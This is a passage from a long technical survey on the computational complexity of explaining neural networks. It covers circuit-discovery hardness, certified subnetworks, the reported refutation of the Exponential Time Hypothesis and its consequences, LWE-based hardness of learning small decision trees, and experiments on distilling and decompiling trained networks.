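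Reducing the number of models in an ensemble helps for trees but not, in general, for neurons. With k trees of at most m leaves each, one can go through every choice of one leaf per tree, discard the contradictory choices and count the votes in the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million choices, which is manageable, while 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Two step neurons are enough to make checking a reason hard. Given a list of numbers and a target, suppose one neuron fires if the selected numbers add up to at least the target and the other fires if they add up to at most the target. Both fire only when the sum equals the target, and deciding whether any selection achieves this is the NP-complete problem Subset Sum. With five neurons, finding a minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. But these examples need weights with many digits. For a fixed number of neurons with small integer weights,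 a table of reachable sums makes it easy to check a reason.

Additive models avoid some of these problems. They apply a separate function to each feature, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that if each feature has only a few possible values, finding a minimum sufficient reason takes polynomial time, even when the functions are neural networks. One can tabulate each function and apply the greedy method from the loan example. If a feature is a long binary number, the table becomes too large, and even checking a reason is coNP-hard when the functions are neural networks.

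### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its internal parts. One of their main tasks is circuit discovery, the search for a small group of neurons that produces a given behaviour. These circuits are pieces of the network rather than arrangements of AND and OR gates, so "subnetwork" is a clearer name.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) defines two basic versions of the problem of deciding whether a network has a sufficient subnetwork with at most u neurons. A subnetwork consists of some of the neurons and all the connections between them. It is locally sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network on one given input, and globally sufficient if it does so on every input. Running a candidate once is enough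 to check local sufficiency, so the local version is in NP. Checking global sufficiency means comparing the two networks on all inputs.

Both versions are NP-hard. One proof starts from Clique, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. The network has four layers: an input neuron, one neuron per vertex, one per edge, and an output neuron. An edge neuron activates only if it receives signals from both of its endpoints, and the output neuron needs signals from k(k−1)/2 edge neurons. If the size limit leaves room for only k vertex neurons, the chosen vertices must form a clique. For a triangle (k = 3), the subnetwork has eight neurons: three vertices, three edges, the input and the output.

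Perhaps the search becomes feasible if the subnetwork is small or the network is shallow? Parameterized complexity studies such questions. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the difficulty can be confined to a small quantity k, so that the running time is some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the input's size. Vertex Cover has this property, with a running time of about 2^k times the size of the graph. Researchers believe that Clique does not. (The failure of ETH removes one argument for this belief but does not refute it.)

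In the clique network, the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the subnetwork are constants or depend only on the clique size k. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a smallest sufficient subnetwork remains hard even if all of these are small. For a clique of ten vertices, the subnetwork has 57 neurons. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but no known method has a running time whose exponent stays fixed as k grows.

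Under a similar unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that finding a small set of input bits whose flips change the decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the weights have few digits.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extend the analysis to other questions that researchers ask about a network's parts:

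- Which neurons belong to every minimal sufficient subnetwork?
- Which neurons change the network's output if we switch them off or hold them at a fixed value?
- Which neurons change the output if we replace their values with those from a run on another input? (This replacement is called patching.)
- How many neurons can we remove, whichever they are, without changing the output?

Many versions of these questions are NP-hard or Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and the hard versions also resist several kinds of approximation. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm for finding small sufficient subnetworks can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size, and polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee results arbitrarily close to the minimum in percentage terms. Allowing random choices or occasional wrong answers does not help. The percentage result is weaker than the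 one for sufficient reasons, because it does not by itself rule out a guarantee of, say, at most twice the minimum size.

An easier goal is a quasi-minimal subnetwork, which is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The search for one starts by listing all the neurons in any order. The full list is sufficient and the empty list is not, so a binary search can find a position where the neurons up to that point are sufficient, but would not be without the last one. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 checks. Switching off that last neuron is certain to break the subnetwork, but the subnetwork may still contain a great many unnecessary neurons. If the checks cover only a few inputs, it may also behave differently from the full network on others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these two weaknesses explain why subnetworks in experiments sometimes look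 faithful when they are not.

### Subnetworks with a proof of faithfulness

Testing a subnetwork on sample inputs leaves open what happens between the samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for all inputs in a region. Their method starts with the full network and tries to remove one component after another:

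1. Take the full network and a copy without the component, and feed the same input to both.
2. Ask the verifier to prove that the outputs of the two differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images.
3. If the proof succeeds, remove the component for good. Otherwise, keep it and go on to the next.

Hadad and colleagues compared this method with the same removal procedure based on sampled inputs. They used image classifiers of the kind that appear in an annual competition for verifiers. The components were single neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, each of which detects one pattern across an image, for the other three datasets. The figures are averages over 100 batches of images, with a separate subnetwork for each batch:

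| Images | Size from sampling | Sampled subnetworks that hold across the neighbourhood | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

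Sampling took less than half a second on average, but more than half of the subnetworks it found failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. Certification took longer, but the subnetworks it produced were more reliable and only slightly larger.

These runs set the removed components to zero, a value they may never take in the working network. A second kind of certificate therefore lets them take any values they could have for inputs in the neighbourhood. This took between 3 and 90 minutes on average. Subnetworks found with the usual fixed values, zero or the component's mean, passed the same test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

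Each certificate covers small changes to particular images, so it does not establish global sufficiency. It also does not show what the remaining neurons compute or whether a person can understand them. The method needs at least one proof for every component it considers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

Removing components one at a time also gives a weaker result for subnetworks than for sufficient reasons. The remaining subnetwork can contain needless parts even if removing any single component would break it. This is possible because adding neurons can break a working subnetwork, whereas fixing more input bits never invalidates a sufficient reason. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the parity of several components. If one component carries the bit y and two others both carry the bit x, the output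 is y because the two copies of x cancel out. Removing any one of the three changes the result, but removing both copies of x does not.

Certifying both kinds of robustness together can solve this problem. If the values allowed for the removed components include every combination they could take in the neighbourhood, adding a component back cannot invalidate the certificate. One pass of removals then gives a subnetwork from which no group of components can be removed without losing the certificate, though it may not be the smallest such subnetwork.

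Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest faithful subnetwork by collecting blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful subnetwork must include at least one. The size of the smallest selection of components that includes a member of every blocking set found so far is a lower bound on the size of any faithful subnetwork. Finding that selection is the NP-complete hitting-set problem, but modern solvers often handle it well. In the experiments, blocking sets of at most three components were sometimes enough for the bound to equal the size of a certified subnetwork, which proves that no smaller faithful subnetwork exists for those images.

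## The unproved assumptions behind the limits

When a verifier proves that no smaller faithful subnetwork exists for a batch of images, the result is unconditional. Most claims that no fast algorithm can find an explanation are weaker, because they depend on conjectures about other problems. One of those conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026.

| Assumption | Results that need it | Standing |
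|---|---|---|
| None | Minimum sizes of DNFs, trees and formulas for parity; the length of exact DNFs for majority; the lack of short descriptions for most functions | Proved |
| P ≠ NP, or NP ≠ RP for randomized learners | Hardness of finding small DNFs and trees from examples or queries, shortest reasons and smallest subnetworks | Open |
| Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that stay hard even with a perfect SAT solver | The same kind of hardness for the shortest equivalent formula and the shortest reason for a network's decision | Open |
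| SAT has no randomized algorithm far faster than exhaustive search | Hardness of finding trees that may be considerably larger than the smallest | Open |
| ETH | Some lower bounds for learning trees and monotone circuits, and for finding the smallest formula from a truth table | Refuted |
| LWE and other average-case assumptions | Hardness of predicting small trees, DNFs and juntas from examples in any form | Open |

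Most results on whether a short explanation exists don't depend on an unproved conjecture. One exception is the belief that some small, deep networks have no polynomial-size formula, which nobody has proved. Results on whether anyone can find an explanation nearly always need a conjecture, and a proof that P = NP would overturn all of those that do.

The assumptions about SAT differ in strength. ETH implies that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, which in turn implies P ≠ NP. Neither converse is known to hold, so ETH could be false even if the weaker assumptions are true.

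### The refutation of ETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. An OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)),

where m is the number of clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, restate the theorem and explain its proof. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, and it needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Since √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0, which ETH rules out.

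OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the exponent in the Lean version has (log log n)² in place of log log n. This makes the result slightly weaker, but it still refutes ETH.

Anthropic's model Claude independently found a similar algorithm. Anthropic dates its core to 16 October and reports that an internal research model produced it with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. This proof also has a Lean version. According to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

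One version of OpenAI's algorithm gradually changes a formula until it splits into independent parts. Dias and Lima illustrate this with the formula (x∨y)∧(y∨z), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Because the clauses share y, we cannot count the solutions of each and multiply. Suppose we replace y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is a number we choose. If we write a∨b as the polynomial 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), multiply the two clauses and sum over all eight assignments, we get 5 − 2T.

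At T = 0 the sum is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into two parts that share no variables, and the sum is the product of two easy counts, 3 · 1 = 3. The value 3 and the slope −2 at that point determine the line, which equals 5 at T = 0.

With more variables, the sum becomes a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm needs its values and several derivatives at many settings of T. The formula rarely splits completely. Clauses in one group may still depend on a few totals from other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are 1, so the algorithm tries every combination of these totals. Smaller groups are quicker to search but require more totals or more derivatives. The proof balances these effects so that the total time stays below 2^(cn) for every c, once n is large enough. OpenAI's best bound, in an appendix, uses a different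 method that combines small tables of numbers along a network.

### What happens at real sizes

The improvement over exhaustive search grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. With natural logarithms, log log n/√(log n) is 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. The O in the exponent also hides a constant. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant is 2, the bound falls below the 2ⁿ steps of exhaustive search only above about 10³² variables, and if it is 10, only above about 10^3517. They also extracted the actual constants from the appendix for formulas whose number of clauses is at most proportional to the number of variables. For these formulas, the guaranteed running time falls below 2ⁿ only when the variables and clauses together number more than 2^(10⁹).

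Neither OpenAI's algorithm nor Anthropic's speeds up the solution of any formula that fits in a computer. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider finds from the algorithm's settings that the version in the main text tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The version in the appendix does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of Anthropic's type gives any speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

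ETH was just as uninformative about real input sizes while people believed it. If 3-SAT had required time 2^(n/10,000), ETH would have been true, but that bound would have guaranteed only about a thousand steps for 100,000 variables. Limits derived from ETH have the same weakness. Suppose a theorem gives a lower bound of n^(c·log n) on the time for some learning problem, with c > 0 unspecified. If c is 0.01, the exponent for 1,000 inputs is 0.1, and the theorem excludes nothing of interest. NP-hardness is also a statement about growth, whereas the 524,288 terms that a DNF needs for the parity of 20 bits are an exact count for that size.

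### Results that lost their premise

A proof that assumes ETH no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. It was false for at least one problem, Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into separate groups in which all vertices are joined to each other. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve this problem in time 2^o(k)·n^O(1), but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one. For many other problems, the refutation of ETH gives no faster algorithm. Computational Complexity cites Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem, where translating an instance into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

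The main candidate to replace ETH is a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990, before ETH was proposed. It states that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, call this the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) and prove it equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L. The new algorithms divide the exponent n by roughly √(log n). To refute SH, an algorithm would have to divide it by a fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, which eventually grows much faster than √(log n).

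Many lower bounds that follow from ETH also follow from SH, with slightly smaller exponents. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s (its variables plus its clauses) into an instance of another problem of size s^b. An algorithm that solved that problem in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) on instances of size N would also solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^(1−bε)), which would contradict SH. Brunner and colleagues prove this rule and extend it to randomized algorithms. The rule repairs the exponential lower bound for learning decision trees with queries, whose reduction is polynomial, if SH also holds for randomized algorithms. Alekhnovich and colleagues had already used this kind of assumption instead of ETH for their theorem about learning trees from examples.

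SH also appears to be enough to preserve most of the results in the July 2026 paper on monotone circuits, which use only AND and OR. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* considers a target computed by a monotone formula of size n over n inputs. Assuming ETH for randomized algorithms, learning the target from examples takes time n^Ω(log n), even if the learner may return a monotone circuit of size n^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. A person could hardly read a circuit that large, so learning remains hard even when the output doesn't have to be readable.

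The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula F and constructs a second formula stating that F has a short proof of unsatisfiability. If F is satisfiable, this statement is false and fairly easy to disprove. If F is unsatisfiable, any disproof in the proof system used is very complicated. Known theorems convert an easy disproof into a small monotone formula that fits a set of labelled examples. When there is no easy disproof, they give examples that no moderately larger monotone circuit predicts well.

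The second formula is large, with N = 2^O(√v) variables and clauses, where v is the number of variables in the first formula. So v is about (log N)², and a 3-SAT bound of 2^Ω(v) becomes N^Ω(log N). Under the randomized form of SH, v^(1−ε) replaces v in the exponent, and the bound becomes about N^((log N)^(1−2ε)). The exponent still grows with N, so learning takes more than polynomial time.

Rahul Ilango showed in 2021 that, under ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the size of the smallest formula for a given truth table. This result is harder to recover under SH, because the proof depends on a logarithmic factor that SH is too coarse to capture. A related problem, k × k Clique, illustrates the difficulty. The vertices of a graph are arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one from each row so that all the chosen vertices are joined to each other. There are k^k = 2^(k·log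 k) ways to choose. A 3-SAT formula of size s fits into a grid with k·log k proportional to s, so an algorithm that solved k × k Clique in time 2^O(k) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(s/log s). Brunner and colleagues point out that this would contradict ETH but not SH.

Ilango's reduction starts from a close relative of this grid problem and produces a truth table with 2^O(k) rows. A minimizer that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table would therefore take 2^O(k) time, which SH does not rule out. The 2022 lower bound for learning trees by Koch, Strassle and Tan rules out running times only up to about n^(log log s) for trees with s leaves, so it probably needs more than SH as well.

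Two more precise conjectures could restore Ilango's conclusion:

- Szeider proposes assuming directly that k × k Clique has no algorithm with running time 2^o(k·log k)·L^O(1), where L is the length of the input. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute this. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) explains that direct translations of the grid problem into SAT need either too many variables or clauses that grow with k.
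- Li proposes that SAT has no randomized algorithm with running time 2^(L/(log L)^c). Brunner and colleagues report that the new algorithms refute this for c < 1/2 and leave it open for larger c. If it holds for some c between 1/2 and 1, a 2^O(s/log s) algorithm for 3-SAT is impossible.

Known algorithms already come close to refuting both conjectures. The known method divides the exponent by about √(log n), and dividing it by log n would refute Li's conjecture for every c below 1. Known algorithms are much further from refuting SH. If SH also fails, Brunner and colleagues suggest falling back on the assumption that SAT takes time at least 2^(L^β) for some β > 0, and after that on the assumption that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm.

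The new algorithms take far more than polynomial time, so they don't affect the assumptions P ≠ NP and NP ≠ RP or the NP-hardness results that rely on them.

### Encryption as a source of hard examples

Most of these NP-hardness results concern a learner that must return rules of a required form. Proving NP-hardness for learners that may return any predictor would be much harder. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* cites a 2008 theorem by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao, which shows that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if a standard reduction proved such a result for general circuits. This hierarchy is an endless series of complexity classes that begins with NP and Σ₂ᵖ. In a collapse, all levels above some point would be equal, which most researchers do not expect.

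Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced another route, based on cryptography, in 1989. In a public-key encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore encrypt thousands of random bits and label each ciphertext with the bit it encrypts. The labels are what decryption with the secret key would produce, so a learner that can predict them for new ciphertexts has broken the scheme, whatever form its predictor takes.

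Kearns and Valiant concluded that if RSA or certain related schemes are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits (small networks of step neurons). These functions are fairly complex because they have to carry out decryption. For a long time, comparable results for the simplest rule languages relied on less familiar assumptions. In 2010, Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson obtained such a result for juntas, here functions that depend on only about log N of their N input bits, and hence for small decision trees, but they used two assumptions of their own. In 2025, Servedio still listed as open the question of whether more familiar assumptions would suffice.

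*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) bases the hardness of learning juntas and small decision trees on learning with errors (LWE), one of the foundations of modern cryptography. An LWE instance is a list of linear equations modulo a number q, all with the same secret solution s, in which each right-hand side contains a small random error. The problem is to tell such a list from one with random right-hand sides. Without the errors, ordinary elimination of variables would solve it quickly.

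Vardi uses n secret numbers and q = n². In a toy example with n = 4 and q = 16, the secret might be s = (3, 1, 5, 2). An equation with coefficients (2, 7, 1, 4) then has the exact right-hand side 6 + 7 + 5 + 8 = 26, which is 10 modulo 16. With an error of 1, the listed value is 11.

### Turning decryption into a small tree

Vardi's proof turns a fast learner for juntas into a fast algorithm for LWE:

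1. **Encrypt random bits.** The public key is a list of M noisy equations. To encrypt a bit, add up a random selection of these equations, and add q/2 to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. The ciphertext consists of the summed coefficients u and the right-hand side w. The owner of the secret subtracts the exact value, obtained from u and s, from w. A result near 0 means the bit is 0, and a result near q/2 means it is 1. In the toy example, take u = (2, 7, 1, 4), an error of 1 and the bit 1. Then w is 10 + 1 + 8 = 19, or 3 modulo 16. Subtracting 10 gives 9 modulo 16, which is closer to 8 than to 0.
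2. **Replace the ciphertext by lookup tables.** Ordinary decryption reads all of u. Instead, divide u into blocks of t numbers and, for each block, list the contribution to the sum for every possible secret block. In the toy example with t = 2, there are two tables of 256 entries. Decryption reads the entry for (3, 1) in the first table, which is 2·3 + 7·1 = 13, and the entry for (5, 2) in the second, which is 1·5 + 4·2 = 13. Their sum is again 26. The entries change from one ciphertext to the next, but the secret fixes the positions at which decryption reads them. The input now has 2,052 bits, and decryption depends on only 12 of them.
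3. **Round the numbers.** Decryption only has to tell a result near 0 from one near q/2, so it can tolerate small errors in each entry. With J blocks, it is enough to keep a number of leading bits proportional to log J. The label then depends on only about J·log J input bits.
4. **Use the learner to recognise LWE.** Take a list of equations that may be genuine or random, use it as the public key and train the learner on encrypted bits. If the list is genuine, the learner predicts the bit in a fresh ciphertext well. If it is random, the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit, and the learner does no better than a coin toss. Its success rate therefore reveals which kind of list it was.

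The random case in step 4 works because Vardi takes M = (n + 1)·⌈log₂ q⌉ + 2n equations, which gives at least 2^(2n) times as many selections of equations as possible ciphertexts. For most random lists, a random selection then gives a nearly uniform ciphertext, and adding q/2 to a uniform number modulo q leaves it uniform.

Longer blocks reduce the number of relevant bits but enlarge the input. In the toy example, blocks of one number give a 260-bit input, and decryption reads 20 of those bits. Vardi chooses the block length so that the tables stay just small enough for the whole procedure to contradict the LWE assumption.

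The strength of the result depends on how hard LWE is. If no algorithm can recognise LWE in time 2^o(n), then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on κ of N input bits once κ grows faster than log log N·log log log N. A decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves can compute such a junta, so polynomial-time algorithms also cannot learn trees with far fewer than N leaves. For trees with N leaves, Vardi rules out running times of N^o(log N/(log log N)²). Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm takes N^O(log N) time, so it is close to optimal even among learners that may return any predictor. These results hold at an error of 10%, and boosting extends them to predictors only slightly better than guessing.

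A similar theorem holds under a weaker assumption. If, for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm recognises LWE in time 2^O(n^β), then polynomial-time learning is impossible once κ reaches the order of (log N)^(1/β−1)·(log log N)². For β = 2/3, this is √(log N)·(log log N)².

These bounds reveal little about problems of realistic size. If we ignore constants, √(log N)·(log log N)² is smaller than log N only when N exceeds 2^65,536. The construction is also enormous at the key sizes used in practice. With n = 1,000 and blocks of 20 numbers, decryption depends on about 408 bits, but the tables contain about 2^407 bits. Vardi's theorem, like the refutation of ETH, describes how the difficulty grows, so it does not show that a tree with 50 leaves over 1,000 inputs is hard to learn.

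### How safe the LWE assumption is

LWE has better support than most average-case assumptions. Both of Vardi's versions hold if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high-dimensional space) are hard enough for quantum computers in the worst case. An algorithm that recognised typical LWE instances would therefore also help quantum computers solve the hardest instances of those lattice problems.

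The new 3-SAT algorithms do not obviously refute the assumption. Encoding an LWE instance directly as a 3-SAT formula takes on the order of n² variables or more, so even a subexponential algorithm would need far more than the 2^O(n) time of known attacks on LWE.

Practical encryption also relies on LWE. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The main one for encryption, ML-KEM, uses a structured form of LWE, so a practical attack on general LWE at similar sizes would break it too.

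But ML-KEM staying secure would not confirm an assumption about how the running time of attacks grows. Somebody could find an algorithm for LWE that takes 2^o(n) time but beats existing attacks only at astronomical sizes, as happened with 3-SAT. That would remove the premise of Vardi's strongest bounds without endangering any encrypted message. The version with a fixed β would survive unless the algorithm reduced the exponent by a factor of some fixed power of n. Vardi needs this version for only one value of β, such as 0.51, to rule out polynomial-time learning of trees with N leaves.

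### Predicting a network and explaining it

Hardness results for improper learning limit what one can infer from examples. They do not show that distillation is hard, because the network being distilled already predicts its own answers. Distillation is hard only because the new model must have a required form, such as a small tree, so the relevant limits are the NP-hardness results.

Someone who has the network's weights can defeat Vardi's construction by choosing the inputs. The encryption scheme is secure only as long as an attacker cannot have arbitrary inputs decrypted. If a network decrypts the toy ciphertexts, the query method for finding a junta's relevant inputs locates the positions that the network reads in the tables, and those positions reveal the secret (3, 1, 5, 2).

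Cryptographic hardness does matter to an outsider who has only a record of decisions, such as an auditor who can see a company's past loan applications and their outcomes. If Vardi's assumption holds, then for some functions with small trees, no efficient method could predict the next outcome from such a record, however long. The obstacle would disappear if the auditor could submit their own applications. The hardness result also requires the record to come from a very unusual distribution, because Vardi's inputs are tables that all repeat the same ciphertext in different forms. Vardi leaves open whether juntas and small trees are also hard to learn from uniformly random inputs.

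The theorem also applies to training, because training a network on random labelled examples is a learning algorithm. No efficient training procedure can therefore succeed on all of Vardi's targets, although a programmer who knows the secret can still build a network by hand that computes one of them. If a network reached high accuracy by ordinary training, its task was learnable from the available data, which rules out the cases where prediction itself is intractable. High accuracy does not guarantee that the network has a short rule list or that anyone can find one. The graph-colouring examples, for instance, are easy to predict but hard to fit with three rules.

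## What attempts on trained networks have found

The hardness proofs all construct their own difficult networks or data. Training produces networks differently, so only experiments can show whether trained networks have short explanations. Finding a short explanation that matches a network settles the question for that network, but failing to find one does not, because the method may have missed one that exists.

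### Trees, formulas and diagrams

In an early attempt, *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), a convolutional network was trained to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, and a decision tree was then trained to imitate it. The network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. Each node of the tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, rather than testing a single one, and the sum determines which branch to take. With eight levels of tests, the tree classified 96.76% of test images correctly, compared with 94.45% for a tree of the same kind trained only on the correct labels.

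The network and the tree can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagreed on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the test images. The full tree has 255 filters with about 200,000 weights, and a single decision uses eight of them, with 6,272 weights. A person can look at a filter as a picture, and in a smaller tree one filter responds to the two areas that would close a 3 into an 8. Imitation worked less well on a data set of capital letters described by numerical attributes, where the networks were right 95.9% of the time and a nine-level tree 81.0%, so they disagreed on at least 14.9% of cases. Frosst and Hinton fixed each tree's depth in advance and adjusted the filters by gradient descent, so a better tree of the same size may exist.

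Formulas can be much shorter than this when the data are simple. Jaakkola and colleagues first tried their search for minimal explanations on combinatorial problems, such as placing n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, their 2023 follow-up, applied a similar approach to three public tabular data sets. For each length, a solver searched for the formula with the fewest errors. The most accurate formulas did about as well as other methods but partly fitted noise in the sample, so the group used cross-validation to choose shorter ones that people could read.

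These formulas explain the labels in a table, not a network, but an accurate formula also agrees on most cases with any accurate network for the same table. If the network is right on 95% of cases and the formula on 94%, they agree on at least 89%. The cases where they disagree may still be the important ones, for instance if they all concern one group of loan applicants.

An exact translation avoids that problem, and it is sometimes feasible for small networks with step neurons. For a neuron with 256 binary inputs whose weights are all 1 or −1, a decision diagram can read the inputs in order and track only the running sum. After i inputs there are at most i + 1 possible sums, so the diagram needs at most 32,896 nodes. But a diagram for eight such neurons together may have to track eight sums at once, which allows up to 2⁶⁴ combinations before the last input. Many combinations lead to the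 same answers and can share a node, but this is not guaranteed to keep the diagram to a manageable size.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* compiled networks trained on handwritten digits into compact sentential decision diagrams, which can branch on a statement about several bits instead of on one bit. No one would read such a diagram in full, but a program can use it to answer questions that are intractable for networks in general. In the case study, two networks with very high accuracy differed greatly in robustness, the number of pixels one typically has to flip to change a decision. Some trained networks therefore avoid the worst case for exact compilation, at least at this size.

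### Programs recovered from small transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training can produce short programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. "Select" scores how relevant each earlier position is, "aggregate" averages information over positions using those scores, and an element-wise operation transforms the result at each position separately.

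The method first rewrites the transformer as a RASP program with exactly the same behaviour, if each layer normalisation (a step that rescales the internal values) can be replaced by a linear function. The program has a variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The method then removes the parts of the program that have little effect on the output and tries to replace learned matrices with simple predefined operations, such as "select the previous position".

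On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer gave a program of 56 lines and a four-layer one gave a program of 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to three lines. The short program averages the characters seen so far into a table of frequencies, uses each frequency as that character's score, and picks the character with the highest score.

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They called a decompilation successful if the short program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of random test inputs, where one wrong position anywhere in the output counts as a mismatch. Success depended strongly on whether the model could handle the longer inputs:

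| Kind of task | Decompiled, if the model handled longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (copying, sorting, counting and so on) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep, and its program has four lines. The program averages over the string so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It allows another opening bracket when the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, this means that fewer than four brackets are open, so this kind of rule works for strings of any length.

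Counting lines makes these programs seem somewhat simpler than they are. The threshold rule for brackets is in an element-wise operation that no stock operation could replace. That operation takes up one line, but it is a small neural network, which a full count of the explanation's length would include. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by inspecting its outputs.

For each task, Huang and colleagues kept the model that handled longer inputs best, and they chose tasks of a kind that theorists already study in terms of short programs. The result therefore shows that when a short program exists and training finds a solution that works at every length, the network often contains that program in recoverable form. It provides little evidence about tasks for which nobody knows a short program.

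The method decompiled the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed on the one for depth three because the linear replacement did not work for its layer normalisation. The correct behaviour at depth three has a short description, which is the rule above with three in place of four, so the failure comes from the method or, at most, from the way that particular network computes its answers. The failures on models that broke down on longer inputs are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models rely on heuristics with no short program, in which case the method should fail, but they have not proved that no such program exists.

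Rule-based descriptions of a real language model are much longer. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) studied GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. It described "features", recurring patterns in the output of the attention layers, by rules that link words in the text to the words they make more likely. A typical rule says that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". Most features needed around 100 such rules for a good description. Over a quarter also involved rules of absence, in which a word such as "Montreal" suppresses the prediction. At 100 rules each, 10,000 features would need a million rules for the attention layers alone. The paper found no concise rules for other features, though it tried only a few types of rule.

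### Training for sparse circuits

Another option is to train a network that is easier to explain. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing the great majority of weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

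One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit is small enough to describe in two sentences. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with similar prediction accuracy.

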